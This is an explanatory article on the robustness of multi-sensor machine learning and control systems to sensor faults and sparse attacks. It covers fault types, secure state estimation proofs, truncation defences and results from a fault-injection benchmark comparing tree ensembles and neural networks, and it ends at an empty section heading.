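# Machine learning models with many sensors: what happens when a few fail or are tampered with

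## Sensor channels, faults and attacks

Many machine learning models use readings from several sensors. A chemical plant has gauges for pressure, flow and temperature, a motorway has detectors along its lanes, a fitness band measures pulse and movement, and a self-driving car may combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. From such readings a model can estimate a quantity that nobody measures directly, forecast the next few hours, or decide which of several conditions a system is in. But sensors break, and people sometimes falsify their readings. Researchers study how wrong a model's output becomes when a minority of its sensors report false values, and what designers can do about it. Control engineers study this problem in systems whose equations they know, while machine learning researchers study it in models learned from data. The two groups often use different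 words for the same thing.

### From readings to an estimate

A *channel* is the stream of readings that one sensor, or one axis of a sensor, feeds to the model. An accelerometer that measures movement in three directions supplies three channels. The model receives a window of recent readings, arranged like a table with C columns, one per channel, and T rows, one per time step. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a wrist-worn device with C = 6 (blood volume pulse, skin conductance, temperature and three axes of acceleration) and T = 512. Its models estimate the wearer's heart rate from these 3,072 numbers. Other tasks have many more channels. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses models that take 96 hourly readings from each of 862 freeway detectors and forecast the next 96 hours for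 every detector.

Both groups first standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero is then the channel's average value, and one unit is one standard deviation, whatever the sensor measures.

The model is a function f, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss L, such as the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. An ensemble of decision trees takes the table as one long list of T × C numbers. A transformer of the kind that Brandt and colleagues test takes each row, meaning all channels at one moment, as a unit and weighs the moments against each other. A classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. The *clean error* is the model's error when every sensor works.

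*Fusion* is the combination of several sensors in one model, and designers can place it at different depths. In early fusion, the raw readings enter one network together. The network can learn fine relations between channels, such as how a pulse signal jumps when the wrist moves, but a false reading affects the calculation from the first step. In middle fusion, a small network for each sensor condenses the raw data into a list of features, and a later part of the model combines the features. This suits a camera and a lidar, because an image and a cloud of distance points do not fit naturally into one table. In late fusion, a separate model for each sensor reaches its own decision, and a rule such as a vote or an average merges the decisions. A false sensor then corrupts only one of these decisions, but the system cannot learn relations between the raw channels.

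The effect of a bad sensor depends on what the sensors measure as well as where their data are combined. Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira (2017), in *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, call fusion competitive when every sensor measures the same variable, as several thermometers on one object do, and cooperative when the sensors measure different things that together yield something new, as water temperature and conductivity yield salinity. In competitive fusion, the other sensors can outvote a bad one. But if the only conductivity sensor in the salinity example fails, a model can only infer the missing reading from other quantities.

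### How sensors fail

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the sensor's output when the system under test is behaving normally. They sort faults by the shape of the deviation rather than its physical cause. Jesus and colleagues give a similar list for wireless sensor networks and include saturation, which they call "trimming". In the formulas below, x(t) is the true value at time t and r(t) is the reading that reaches the model.

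| Fault | Formula | One way it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | r(t) = x(t) + b | The bond between a thermocouple and a surface decays, so the junction stays cooler than the surface |
| Scaling | r(t) = a · x(t) | A piezoelectric crystal loosens from its base and receives only part of the stress |
| Drift | r(t) = x(t) + d(t), where d(t) changes slowly with time | Long exposure to heat shifts a resistance thermometer, by as much as several degrees a year |
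| Noise | r(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is random with mean zero | Stray magnetic fields disturb a position sensor |
| Outliers | r(t) = x(t) + m(t) · e(t), where m(t) is 1 at a few random moments and otherwise 0 | Software decodes an out-of-range code as an extreme value |
| Saturation | r(t) = min(max(x(t), −h), h) | The true value passes the end of the sensor's range |
| Stuck value | r(t) = c for a stretch of time | The sensor jams at one reading |
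| Silence | r(t) = 0, or no reading at all | A lead wire loses contact |

The outlier mechanism comes from Windmann and colleagues, and most of the other causes come from Balaban and colleagues. The formulas are close to those in MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues' benchmark for injecting such faults into recorded data.

Papers do not use the names in the table consistently. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" for a constant offset, while *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) uses the word only for a change over time in a sensor's offset or gain. Balaban and colleagues define the noise fault as pure noise that replaces the true signal, whereas the two benchmarks add noise to the signal. Added noise is a much milder fault at low noise levels, so a claim that a model "tolerates noise" depends on which formula the test used. Windmann and colleagues also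 test timing faults, in which a channel's values are correct but their timing is stretched or compressed.

Some faults are hard to spot. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart homes, notes that a stuck value can lie inside the expected operating range, as when a thermometer sticks at an ordinary temperature. When a sensor sends no reading, software has to put some number in the gap, so the same broken wire can produce quite different errors in two systems. A raw zero from a thermometer in a warm room means freezing point, which is a gross error. A zero inserted after standardisation means an average temperature, which does far less harm. Windmann and colleagues instead repeat the last valid reading, so their missing data reach the model as a stuck value.

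Several sensors can also fail together from a single cause, which is called a *common-cause failure*. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every thermistor channel at once. Counting faults as if they were independent does not account for such failures.

### How an attack differs from a fault

Sensor faults occur regardless of which model uses the data. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) distinguishes faults, which follow from the laws of physics and the properties of the hardware, from attacks, which an intelligent adversary designs. Windmann and colleagues leave attacks out of their fault tests because an attack algorithm builds its changes against a particular model's objective. A fault benchmark estimates the *average* loss over some distribution of errors, whereas an attacker seeks the *maximum* loss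 over all the changes they are allowed to make. The average can be low while the maximum is very high, so a model that does well on a fault benchmark may still be vulnerable to attack. However, a model that withstands every possible attack on two channels also withstands every fault on two channels, provided that the faults are no larger than the changes allowed to the attacker.

An attacker can also choose readings that look valid. Suppose the true state of a system is s and untampered sensors report M·s, where M is a known matrix. If the attacker adds M·z to the readings, the sensors report M·(s + z), exactly what they would report if the state were s + z. No check on those readings alone can expose the change. An attacker who controls only a few sensors has fewer choices of z, because M·z must be zero for all the others. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012)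 calls this kind of tampering a stealth attack. It also describes replay attacks, which disturb the process and reset the measurements to match those of an undisturbed system.

An attacker can also imitate an ordinary fault, as *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out, and a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. For example, recalibrating a sensor does not remove an intruder from the network. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty measurement.

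### The sparse threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do. Let Δ be a table of changes with the same shape as the input X, so that the model receives X + Δ. The *support* of Δ is the set of its nonzero entries, and the *ℓ0 norm*, ‖Δ‖₀, is the number of entries in the support. (It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count.) In a *sparse attack*, the attacker changes at most k entries, where k is the *budget*, but may change each of them by a large amount.

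For sensors, it often makes more sense to count altered channels than altered entries. Falsifying the wrist device's pulse signal for the entire window changes up to 512 entries but only one channel. An ordinary ℓ0 budget of 512 would also let the attacker alter 85 moments in each of the six channels, which requires control of all six. *Channel sparsity* counts the columns of Δ that contain any change, so it fits an attacker who has taken over particular devices. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) covers both kinds of count and calls the one for groups of inputs the group ℓ0 norm.

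Attack models also differ in whether they limit the size of each change. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) assumes a known upper bound on the number of attacked sensors, but places no limit on how large the changes are or how they vary over time. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) limits both the number of series the attacker can change and the magnitude of the changes. A theorem that holds for changes of any size is stronger, but in practice a simple range check would stop many very large changes.

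Researchers also disagree on whether the set of attacked sensors can change over time. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) assumes that it stays fixed, because an attacker is unlikely to give up a sensor already under control. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) objects that an attacker who knows of this assumption can defeat the decoder by switching sensors, and gives the example of a driver who turns each traffic light green on approaching it. A fixed set seems to be the better assumption when the attacker has hijacked a device, and a changing set when the attacker has broken into the network.

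*Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the usual reasons for assuming that an attack is sparse: the sensors lie far apart, and the attacker's resources are limited. The assumption is plausible for detectors spread over a road network, but it fails if all readings pass through one gateway that the attacker controls.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a *white-box* attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its parameters, and a *black-box* attack as one where the attacker can only observe its outputs. A black-box attacker can partly make up for this lack of access by practising on a substitute model, because false inputs made to fool one model often fool others too.

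### Small changes to every input

Most research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, instead assumes that the attacker may change every value in the input, but each only slightly (|Δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, a limit on the ℓ∞ norm). The assumption comes from images, where people don't notice a faint pattern over all the pixels. In the best-known example, which Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce, such a pattern makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

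A model can be robust to small changes in every reading without being robust to a large change in one sensor, and vice versa. With ε = 0.1 standard deviations, an attacker can change each of the wrist device's 3,072 readings by up to 0.1, so the total change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A fault that shifts only the pulse channel by 3 standard deviations produces a change of length 3 × √512, or about 68, and moves each of that channel's 512 readings by 30 times the limit. A proof that the model is safe for ε = 0.1 therefore gives no guarantee against this fault.

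The sparse set is also harder to search because it is not convex. If one attack alters only thermometer A and another alters only thermometer B, each is within a budget of one sensor, but their average alters both and exceeds the budget.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the standard way to compute an attack with small changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each reading, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The algorithm takes a step of size α in that direction, Δ ← Δ + α · sign(∇L), and then projects the result back into the permitted set, which for the ℓ∞ limit means clipping every entry to the range from −ε to ε. It repeats both steps a fixed number of times. Despite the word "descent", the attack increases the loss. PGD finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. It can also fail because a defence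 merely hides the useful gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues describe several published defences that did this and soon fell to attacks that worked around it.

*Adversarial training* runs such an attack during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the recorded data, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of max L(f(X + Δ), y), where y is the true value and the maximum is over all permitted changes Δ. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it for each batch, and the model learns from the altered inputs. Each PGD step needs another pass through the network, which multiplies the computation. The method also prepares the model for the changes used in training, which in the benchmark of Windmann and colleagues are general ℓ∞ changes, not sensor faults.

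### Five thermometers

Five thermometers in one room read 20.0, 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 40 degrees. Their mean is 24.0, four degrees too high. Their median, the middle value after sorting, is 20.0. If the last thermometer read 4,000 instead, the mean would be 816 and the median would still be 20.0. An attacker who controls that one thermometer can give the mean any value. For example, the other four readings add up to 80, so a reading of 70 produces a mean of 30. The attacker would need to control three thermometers to move the median far from 20. If two thermometers read 40, the median is at most 20.1, and if three do, it is 40.

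A learned model usually behaves more like the mean. The simplest one is a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅, in which an error of size η on channel i moves the estimate by wᵢη. The most damaging attack on k channels targets those with the largest absolute weights and moves the estimate by η times the sum of those absolute weights. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but its gradient plays the same role for small changes. The gradient is a less reliable guide to large changes, because the network's output may level off or jump. Decision trees only compare readings with thresholds, and readings of 40 and 4,000 will normally fall on the same side of every threshold learned in a room at 20 degrees. The damage therefore stops growing at some point, though it may already be too large by then.

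Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a model that uses the median. When all five thermometers work and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the mean is more accurate than the median, which has about 1.4 times the variance. Minimising error on clean data therefore moves the model towards the mean, and the data contain no broken thermometers to counteract this. Averaging five readings masks noise but only divides a large outlier by five, although Jesus and colleagues remark that averaging can mask both. To get something like the median, a designer has to build it into the model or show the model bad channels during training.

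Even then, the median needs several sensors that measure the same thing. The wrist device has only one pulse channel. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, an offset on that channel causes large errors in the estimated heart rate even though the other five channels are accurate.

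## Proofs about how many bad sensors can be tolerated

Control engineers have proved how many false sensors a system with known equations can withstand, even when its sensors measure different things and so cannot simply outvote a false one. They use the term *secure state estimation* for recovering a system's true state when an unknown few of its readings are false.

### Sparse observability

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. Let s(t) be the state at time step t and r(t) the readings of p sensors. In a linear system,

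s(t+1) = A · s(t)

r(t) = M · s(t) + a(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and M describes how the sensors respond to it. The defender knows both. The attacker controls the same set of at most k sensors throughout. The entries of a(t) can take any value for these sensors and are zero for the rest. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) also allows for control inputs, such as the force of a motor, but the defender knows these and can subtract their effect.

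A system is *observable* if its untampered readings over enough time steps determine its state. For example, the state of a car moving at constant speed is its position and speed. One position sensor makes the car observable, because if it reads 100 metres and then 120 metres one second later, the speed must be 20 metres per second. A speedometer alone would not be enough, because it gives the same reading wherever the car is.

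Shoukry and Tabuada define a system as *q-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any q sensors are removed. They prove that 2k-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient for a defender to recover the state exactly, whichever k sensors the attacker picks and whatever those sensors report. The system needs 2k spare sensors rather than k because the defender doesn't know which k are false.

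### Two states with the same readings

To see why the theorem needs 2k, suppose that the condition fails. Then there is a group of 2k sensors without which two different states, s and s′, produce the same readings. Split this group into two halves of k sensors, G₁ and G₂, and consider two scenarios:

- The true state is s, and the attacker makes the sensors in G₁ report what they would report if the state were s′.
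- The true state is s′, and the attacker makes the sensors in G₂ report what they would report if the state were s.

In both scenarios, the sensors in G₁ report the values for s′, those in G₂ report the values for s, and the rest report values that fit either state. The two scenarios produce the same readings at every time step, so no algorithm can distinguish them.

For the other direction of the proof, suppose that two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most k false sensors. Then at most 2k sensors are false under one explanation or the other. The rest are correct under both, so they give the same readings in both states and cannot determine which one is true. This cannot happen in a 2k-sparse observable system.

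If 2k is at least p, the condition requires the system to remain observable with no sensors left, which is impossible. So no defender can guarantee exact recovery once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

If four sensors measure the same quantity and read 10, 10, 14 and 14, and an attacker could control up to two of them, the readings have two possible explanations. Either the true value is 10 and the last two readings are false, or it is 14 and the first two are false. The average, 12, is wrong in both cases. If the attacker could control only one sensor, at least three correct readings would always agree, so readings of 10, 10, 10 and 14 would mean that the true value is 10.

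To tolerate bad sensors, a system must have fewer than half of its sensors bad, but that is often not enough. Suppose that three thermometers and one conductivity sensor measure the same seawater, and that temperature and conductivity can vary independently. The defender can identify one false thermometer because the other two agree. But the thermometer readings are consistent with any conductivity, so an attacker who controls the conductivity sensor can report any value without being detected, even though only one of the four sensors is bad. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with five sensors, in which two false ones leave two states possible.

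A sensor may not need a duplicate if other sensors' readings over time determine what it measures. For example, a car with three position sensors and one speedometer tolerates one false sensor, even if it is the speedometer. After any two sensors are removed, at least one position sensor remains, and it determines both position and speed. A car with three speedometers and one position sensor tolerates none, because adding 50 metres to every position reading leaves the readings consistent with all three speeds.

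### Detection and correction

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. Mishra and colleagues explain this with the theory of error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over unreliable lines. Such a code turns each message into a longer string of symbols, called a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in at least D places. A receiver can detect up to D − 1 altered symbols, because that many changes cannot turn one codeword into another. It can correct them only if there are fewer than D/2, because the damaged string is then still closest to the original codeword.

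In a sensor system, the state corresponds to the message in an error-correcting code, and the whole record from one sensor corresponds to one symbol. Let q be the largest number for which the system is q-sparse observable. Mishra and colleagues show that the records for any two different states then differ in at least q + 1 sensors. The defender can therefore detect up to q false sensors, and can correct k false sensors if 2k ≤ q.

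*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) connects this result to the *security index*, the smallest number of sensors an attacker needs to falsify readings without any chance of detection. The index equals q + 1. The table applies these rules to the examples above, assuming no noise.

| Sensors | Security index | False sensors the defender can always detect | False sensors the defender can always correct |
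|---|---|---|---|
| Five thermometers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Four thermometers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Three position sensors, one speedometer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three thermometers, one conductivity sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three speedometers, one position sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Detecting an attack can be enough for a machine that can stop safely when its sensors disagree. Detection is less useful for a controller that must keep running, and taking a majority vote afterward may make things worse. If three of four thermometers falsely read 14 and the fourth correctly reads 10, the disagreement reveals the attack, but the majority vote gives 14.

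### Searching for the honest sensors

Even when only one state fits the readings, it can be hard to find. The October 2026 survey *Sparsity in control problems* explains the difficulty by counting equations. Over T time steps, p sensors supply pT equations, but there are n + pT unknowns, made up of the n numbers in the state and one possible falsification per reading. Adding sensors or recording for longer still leaves n more unknowns than equations, because each new reading adds one of each. The defender therefore has to assume that few sensors are false, and looks for the state that requires the fewest false sensors. This minimisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

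The direct method tries every set of p − k sensors. For each set, it fits a state by least squares and checks whether the fit is exact. If it is, the state is correct even if the set includes a few attacked sensors, because at least p − 2k of its sensors are unattacked, and in a 2k-sparse observable system those alone determine the state. The number of sets grows very quickly, from 3,003 when 5 of 15 sensors are attacked to about 4 × 10¹⁵ when 20 of 60 are.

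A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver can skip most of these sets. One part of the solver uses only yes-or-no logic to propose a set of honest sensors, and a second part checks the proposal by least squares. If the fit fails, the second part looks for a small group of sensors that cannot all be honest, and the first part then rules out every set that contains the whole group. With five thermometers, for instance, two that disagree form such a group, so one check eliminates every set that contains both. The solver can always find a conflicting group of at most p − 2k + 1 sensors.

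In the simulations of *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, which included a system with 60 sensors and a budget of 20, these small conflicts reduced the number of rounds about 50-fold on average compared with ruling out one proposal at a time. Adding a second shortcut, which accepts p − 2k sensors as unattacked once they agree on a state, raised the reduction to about 75-fold. This shortcut is safe only if the system is 3k-sparse observable, because otherwise some of the agreeing sensors could be attacked. The proven upper limit on the number of rounds for that 60-sensor system is about 8 × 10¹⁵ with or without the small conflicts, so the speed-up in simulations does not guarantee a quick answer.

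The usual alternative is to minimise the sum of the readings' absolute errors (an ℓ1 norm) instead of the number of false readings. Standard software can do this quickly, but the answer can be wrong even when the original problem has a unique solution. Suppose that four sensors report a quantity directly and a fifth reports ten times the quantity. The true value is 2, so the honest readings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 20, but an attacker changes the last one to 120. An estimate of 2 implies one false reading with an error of 100, while an estimate of 12 implies four false readings whose errors add up to only 40, so the ℓ1 method gives 12.

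*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* also reports simulations in which an ℓ1 method gave wrong answers. These are weaker evidence against the method than the small example above, because half of the 20 sensors gave false readings, and no method is guaranteed to give the right answer under the worst attack on that many sensors.

The survey lists larger gaps for attacks on actuators, the motors and valves that act on the system. A false command changes the system's state itself, and the literature on such attacks is fairly small. More generally, researchers know when it is possible in principle to recover a few unknown inputs that drive a system, but they lack efficient algorithms for doing so as the data arrive. They also have no practical way to bound how long a defender may have to wait before recovery becomes possible.

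### What noise changes

The proofs so far assume that uncorrupted sensors are exact. Mishra and colleagues consider three noisy sensors that measure the same quantity, where one sensor may be corrupted. The two uncorrupted sensors would agree perfectly without noise, but with it no two sensors agree, and any difference between them could be due to noise alone.

Their solution is to observe the system for longer. For each set of p − k sensors, the algorithm runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates an estimate of the state with every new reading, and compares the filter's average errors with those that ordinary noise would cause. If the system is 2k-sparse observable and the observation window is long enough, a set that passes this test very probably gives an estimate about as accurate as the worst set of p − k untampered sensors would. No defender can guarantee better, because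 an attacker can always make the k most useful sensors report only zeros. In one simulation with five sensors, two of them false, only one of the ten possible sets of three passed the test, and it contained no false sensors. However, the false signals in that simulation were random, and an attacker who imitates noise would be harder to detect.

Lee and colleagues assume instead that noise never exceeds a known bound, so their guarantee holds immediately. For four thermometers, where one may be false and the others are accurate to within 0.1 degrees, their rule raises an alarm if any reading differs from the mean by more than 0.2 degrees. If there is no alarm, the mean is within 0.3 degrees of the truth, so an attacker who stays hidden can do little damage.

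The guarantee is much weaker when the remaining sensors only just determine the state. Suppose the car's speedometer gives false readings and the defender has to calculate the speed from two positions measured a tenth of a second apart. If each position can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, the speed can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second. Without noise, exact recovery is either possible or impossible, but with noise, systems range from those that tolerate an attack well to those that barely do.

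### Classifiers with many weak inputs

A classifier often works from many inputs that each carry little information about the class. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study this case with a simple statistical model. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and input i equals y · μᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σᵢ, independent of the noise in the other inputs. The attacker may change any k of the d inputs by any amount. Without an attacker, the best classifier adds up the inputs with weights μᵢ/σᵢ² and outputs the sign of the sum. This classifier can't tolerate even one tampered input, because a large enough change to that input can flip the sign.

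Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, protect the sum by *truncation*. They multiply each input by its weight, discard the k largest and k smallest products, and add up the rest. For the thermometers that read 20.0, 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 40, truncation with equal weights and k = 1 leaves 20.0, 20.0 and 20.1, which average 20.03. The result is the same if the last thermometer reads 4,000. With k = 2, only the median is left.

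If a false term survives the truncation, at least k terms are as large or larger. The surviving term is itself one of the k false ones, so at most k − 1 of those terms are false and at least one is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest term is as small or smaller. Every false term that survives therefore lies between two honest terms, and the attacker cannot move the sum any further by making a false reading more extreme.

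Beliaev and colleagues prove that truncation with well-chosen weights is close to optimal for this model when d is large. If the best possible classifier tolerates a budget of roughly d to some power, truncation tolerates a budget of d to nearly the same power. This comparison ignores slower-growing factors such as log d, so it does not give an exact number of sensors.

When all inputs are equally informative, the power is one half, and the tolerable budget is about √d up to such factors. A rough calculation shows why. Beliaev and colleagues fix the total information so that the best classifier errs about 16 per cent of the time without an attack. With d = 10,000 inputs and σᵢ = 1, each μᵢ is 0.01, so any one input takes almost the same values in both classes. An attacker who alters about 0.4 per cent of the inputs, or 40 on average, can make the readings from either class look like pure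 noise around zero. Both classes then produce the same distribution of readings, much as two states do in the proof for linear systems.

Four times as many inputs would double the number of bad inputs that can be tolerated, but halve it as a share of all inputs. This is because the total information stays fixed, so each input becomes less informative as more are added. If every additional sensor were as informative as the existing ones, the tolerable number would grow roughly in proportion to the number of sensors. The information also has to be spread across inputs, because if one carries nearly all of it, an attacker needs to tamper with only that one, as with the conductivity sensor.

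Beliaev and colleagues also truncated each weighted sum in the first layer of neural networks. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, adversarial training alone did not protect against sparse attacks, but combining it with truncation worked much better. These results come from running attacks, and the optimality proof does not cover these networks.

The method also suits individual readings better than whole channels. The wrist device from the first section supplies 3,072 readings, 512 of them from its pulse sensor. To cover an attack on that whole channel, k must be 512, which removes 1,024 of the 3,072 terms from each sum. The main theorems also assume independent inputs, but readings from one sensor depend strongly on each other.

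### Learned models

The impossibility results also apply to learned models. If two states produce the same readings after an attack, a neural network gets the same input for both and must give the same output. Mishra and colleagues note that their conditions for detection and correction also hold for nonlinear systems without noise, as long as "observable" still means that the remaining readings determine the state.

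The recovery guarantees do not carry over directly to trained networks. They apply to an algorithm that searches for a consistent set of sensors, and ordinary training does not produce such a search because it favours something closer to a mean of the readings. Certificates for trained networks instead bound how much altered inputs can change a particular network's prediction.

A learned model also has no known matrices A and M from which to calculate q. An engineer could remove groups of sensors from recorded data and train a new model on each remaining set, but a large error might come from poor training or too little data instead of a lack of information. A small average error doesn't prove that the remaining sensors provide enough information either, because the recordings may include only situations in which the missing quantity followed the others. In most of the recorded seawater,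 for example, temperature may predict conductivity quite well. A model can use that relation to replace a broken conductivity sensor, but the estimate will be wrong where a river lowers the salinity without changing the temperature.

Even for a system with known equations, the guarantees hold only up to the budget k, and a common-cause failure can exceed it.

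## Fault-injection benchmarks

The recovery proofs do not cover trained networks, so researchers test these networks by experiment. In a *fault-injection benchmark*, they take recordings from working sensors, add artificial faults to some channels, and measure how much the model's error grows. They know the correct answer for every corrupted input because they still have the original recording.

### One faulty channel at a time

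MuViS-C, the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, tests models that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings. Its nine datasets cover two measures of air pollution in Beijing, battery charge, heart rate, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of racing cars in three recordings.

The benchmark compares six models without special defences. XGBoost and CatBoost are ensembles of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The other four are neural networks. ModernTCN slides filters along the time axis, xLSTM-Mixer reads the time steps in order and keeps a memory of them, TST is a transformer, and PatchTSMixer cuts the recording into short patches and mixes them with simple layers.

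Each test corrupts only one channel, with one type of fault at one severity. With ten types of fault and 20 severities from 0.05 to 1, a model that uses the wrist device's six channels goes through 1,200 tests. At full severity, an offset shifts every reading in the channel by three standard deviations, scaling triples each reading's distance from the channel's average, and a stuck sensor reports a value three standard deviations above that average.

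### Three measures of damage

Brandt and colleagues measure error as the root mean squared error, which has the same unit as the estimated quantity. They summarise the tests in three ways:

- The *mean error under corruption* is the average error over all faults, channels and severities.
- The *relative error* is the mean error under corruption divided by the clean error. A value of 1 means no damage on average.
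- The *crossing severity* is the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than a naive predictor, which always outputs the average value from the training data.

The heart rate results show why a reader needs all three. The naive predictor's error is about 22.8 beats per minute.

| Model | Clean error | Mean error under corruption | Relative error | Crossing severity |
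|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1.31 | never crosses |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

PatchTSMixer has the lowest relative error because faults add only about 1 beat per minute, on average, to an error that is already large. With a faulty sensor, its average error is almost twice that of ModernTCN, which has the highest relative error in the table. PatchTSMixer also reaches the naive predictor's error at the lowest severity tested, which an average over 1,200 tests does not show.

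A sensor stuck at severity 0.05 reports a constant value only 0.15 standard deviations from the channel's average, but the channel no longer carries any information. A crossing severity of 0.05 therefore need not mean that a tiny error was enough. The differences in crossing severity between models are not statistically significant across the nine datasets.

### Accurate models and robust models

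The next table combines results from the nine datasets by geometric mean (the ninth root of the product of the nine values). In the first two columns of numbers, Brandt and colleagues divide each model's error by that of the best model on the same dataset, so lower values are better and a model that was best on every dataset would score 1. The best model can differ between the two columns, so dividing one column by the other does not give the relative error.

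| Model | Clean error, normalised | Mean error under corruption, normalised | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| TST | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
| TST with channel masking | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| TST with adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |
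| TST with fault-based pretraining | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model on clean data, but a single faulty channel more than doubles its error on average. XGBoost's error rises by only 28 per cent. CatBoost has the lowest absolute error under corruption, followed closely by XGBoost and xLSTM-Mixer. Brandt and colleagues trained each model once per dataset with a single random seed, so differences as small as 1.202 versus 1.209 may be due to chance.

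The rankings change a great deal between datasets. The following table compares XGBoost with ModernTCN. The last two columns show the mean error under corruption divided by the naive predictor's error, so a value above 1 means that the model is worse on average than the naive predictor.

| Quantity | Channels | Relative error, XGBoost | Relative error, ModernTCN | Share of naive error, XGBoost | Share of naive error, ModernTCN |
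|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse particles (PM10) | 9 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 9 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Battery charge | 7 | 2.16 | 9.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 1.30 | 2.19 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Chemical concentration | 33 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Tyre temperature | 11 | 1.19 | 4.84 | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| Racing car's sideways speed (three recordings) | 22 | 1.21–1.43 | 1.85–1.90 | 0.26–0.32 | 0.33–0.37 |

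For tyre temperature, ModernTCN is the most accurate model when every sensor works and the least accurate when one fails. That dataset is small, with 1,384 windows for training and 280 for testing, so this result is less certain than the others. For heart rate, ModernTCN is the most accurate model in both conditions.

Six of the nine models stay within 1 per cent of their clean error on the chemical plant data, so the plant seems to be the easiest case. But averaging over 33 channels dilutes the damage from any one of them, and XGBoost has little accuracy to lose. Even with every sensor working, its error is about 76 per cent of the naive predictor's, and a single fault of severity 0.25 raises it to the naive level. On the battery data, ModernTCN's error starts at about 4 per cent of the naive predictor's, so even a ninefold increase leaves it at roughly a third of the naive error.

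Stuck values did the most damage, with a relative error of 1.92 averaged over all nine models. Offsets came next at 1.81, followed by steady drift and noise at 1.55 each. Errors were smaller for outliers (1.19) and the two kinds of saturation (1.13 and 1.07). This order depends partly on how the benchmark defines severity. Saturation at severity 0.33 affects only readings more than two standard deviations from the average, which are rare in most channels, whereas a stuck sensor is uninformative at every severity. Brandt and colleagues set the maximum size of a fault at three standard deviations throughout and leave open whether another limit would change the rankings.

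### Why boosted trees may hold up

Brandt and colleagues suggest that boosted trees resist faults because of how they learn, but they did not test this explanation experimentally. The trees may be resistant because they only compare readings with thresholds, which limits the effect of an extreme reading.

When Brandt and colleagues replaced one channel at a time with its average from the training data, XGBoost still did much better than ModernTCN, with a relative error of 1.358 against 2.068. This replacement creates no extreme readings, so extreme readings cannot fully explain the difference. XGBoost may also depend less on any single channel.

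XGBoost's advantage in relative error comes partly from its higher clean error, because the same added error is a smaller fraction of a larger clean error. But both tree ensembles also have low absolute errors under corruption, so they have a real advantage on most of these datasets. The exception is heart rate, where their errors under corruption are more than twice ModernTCN's.

### Three defences on one transformer

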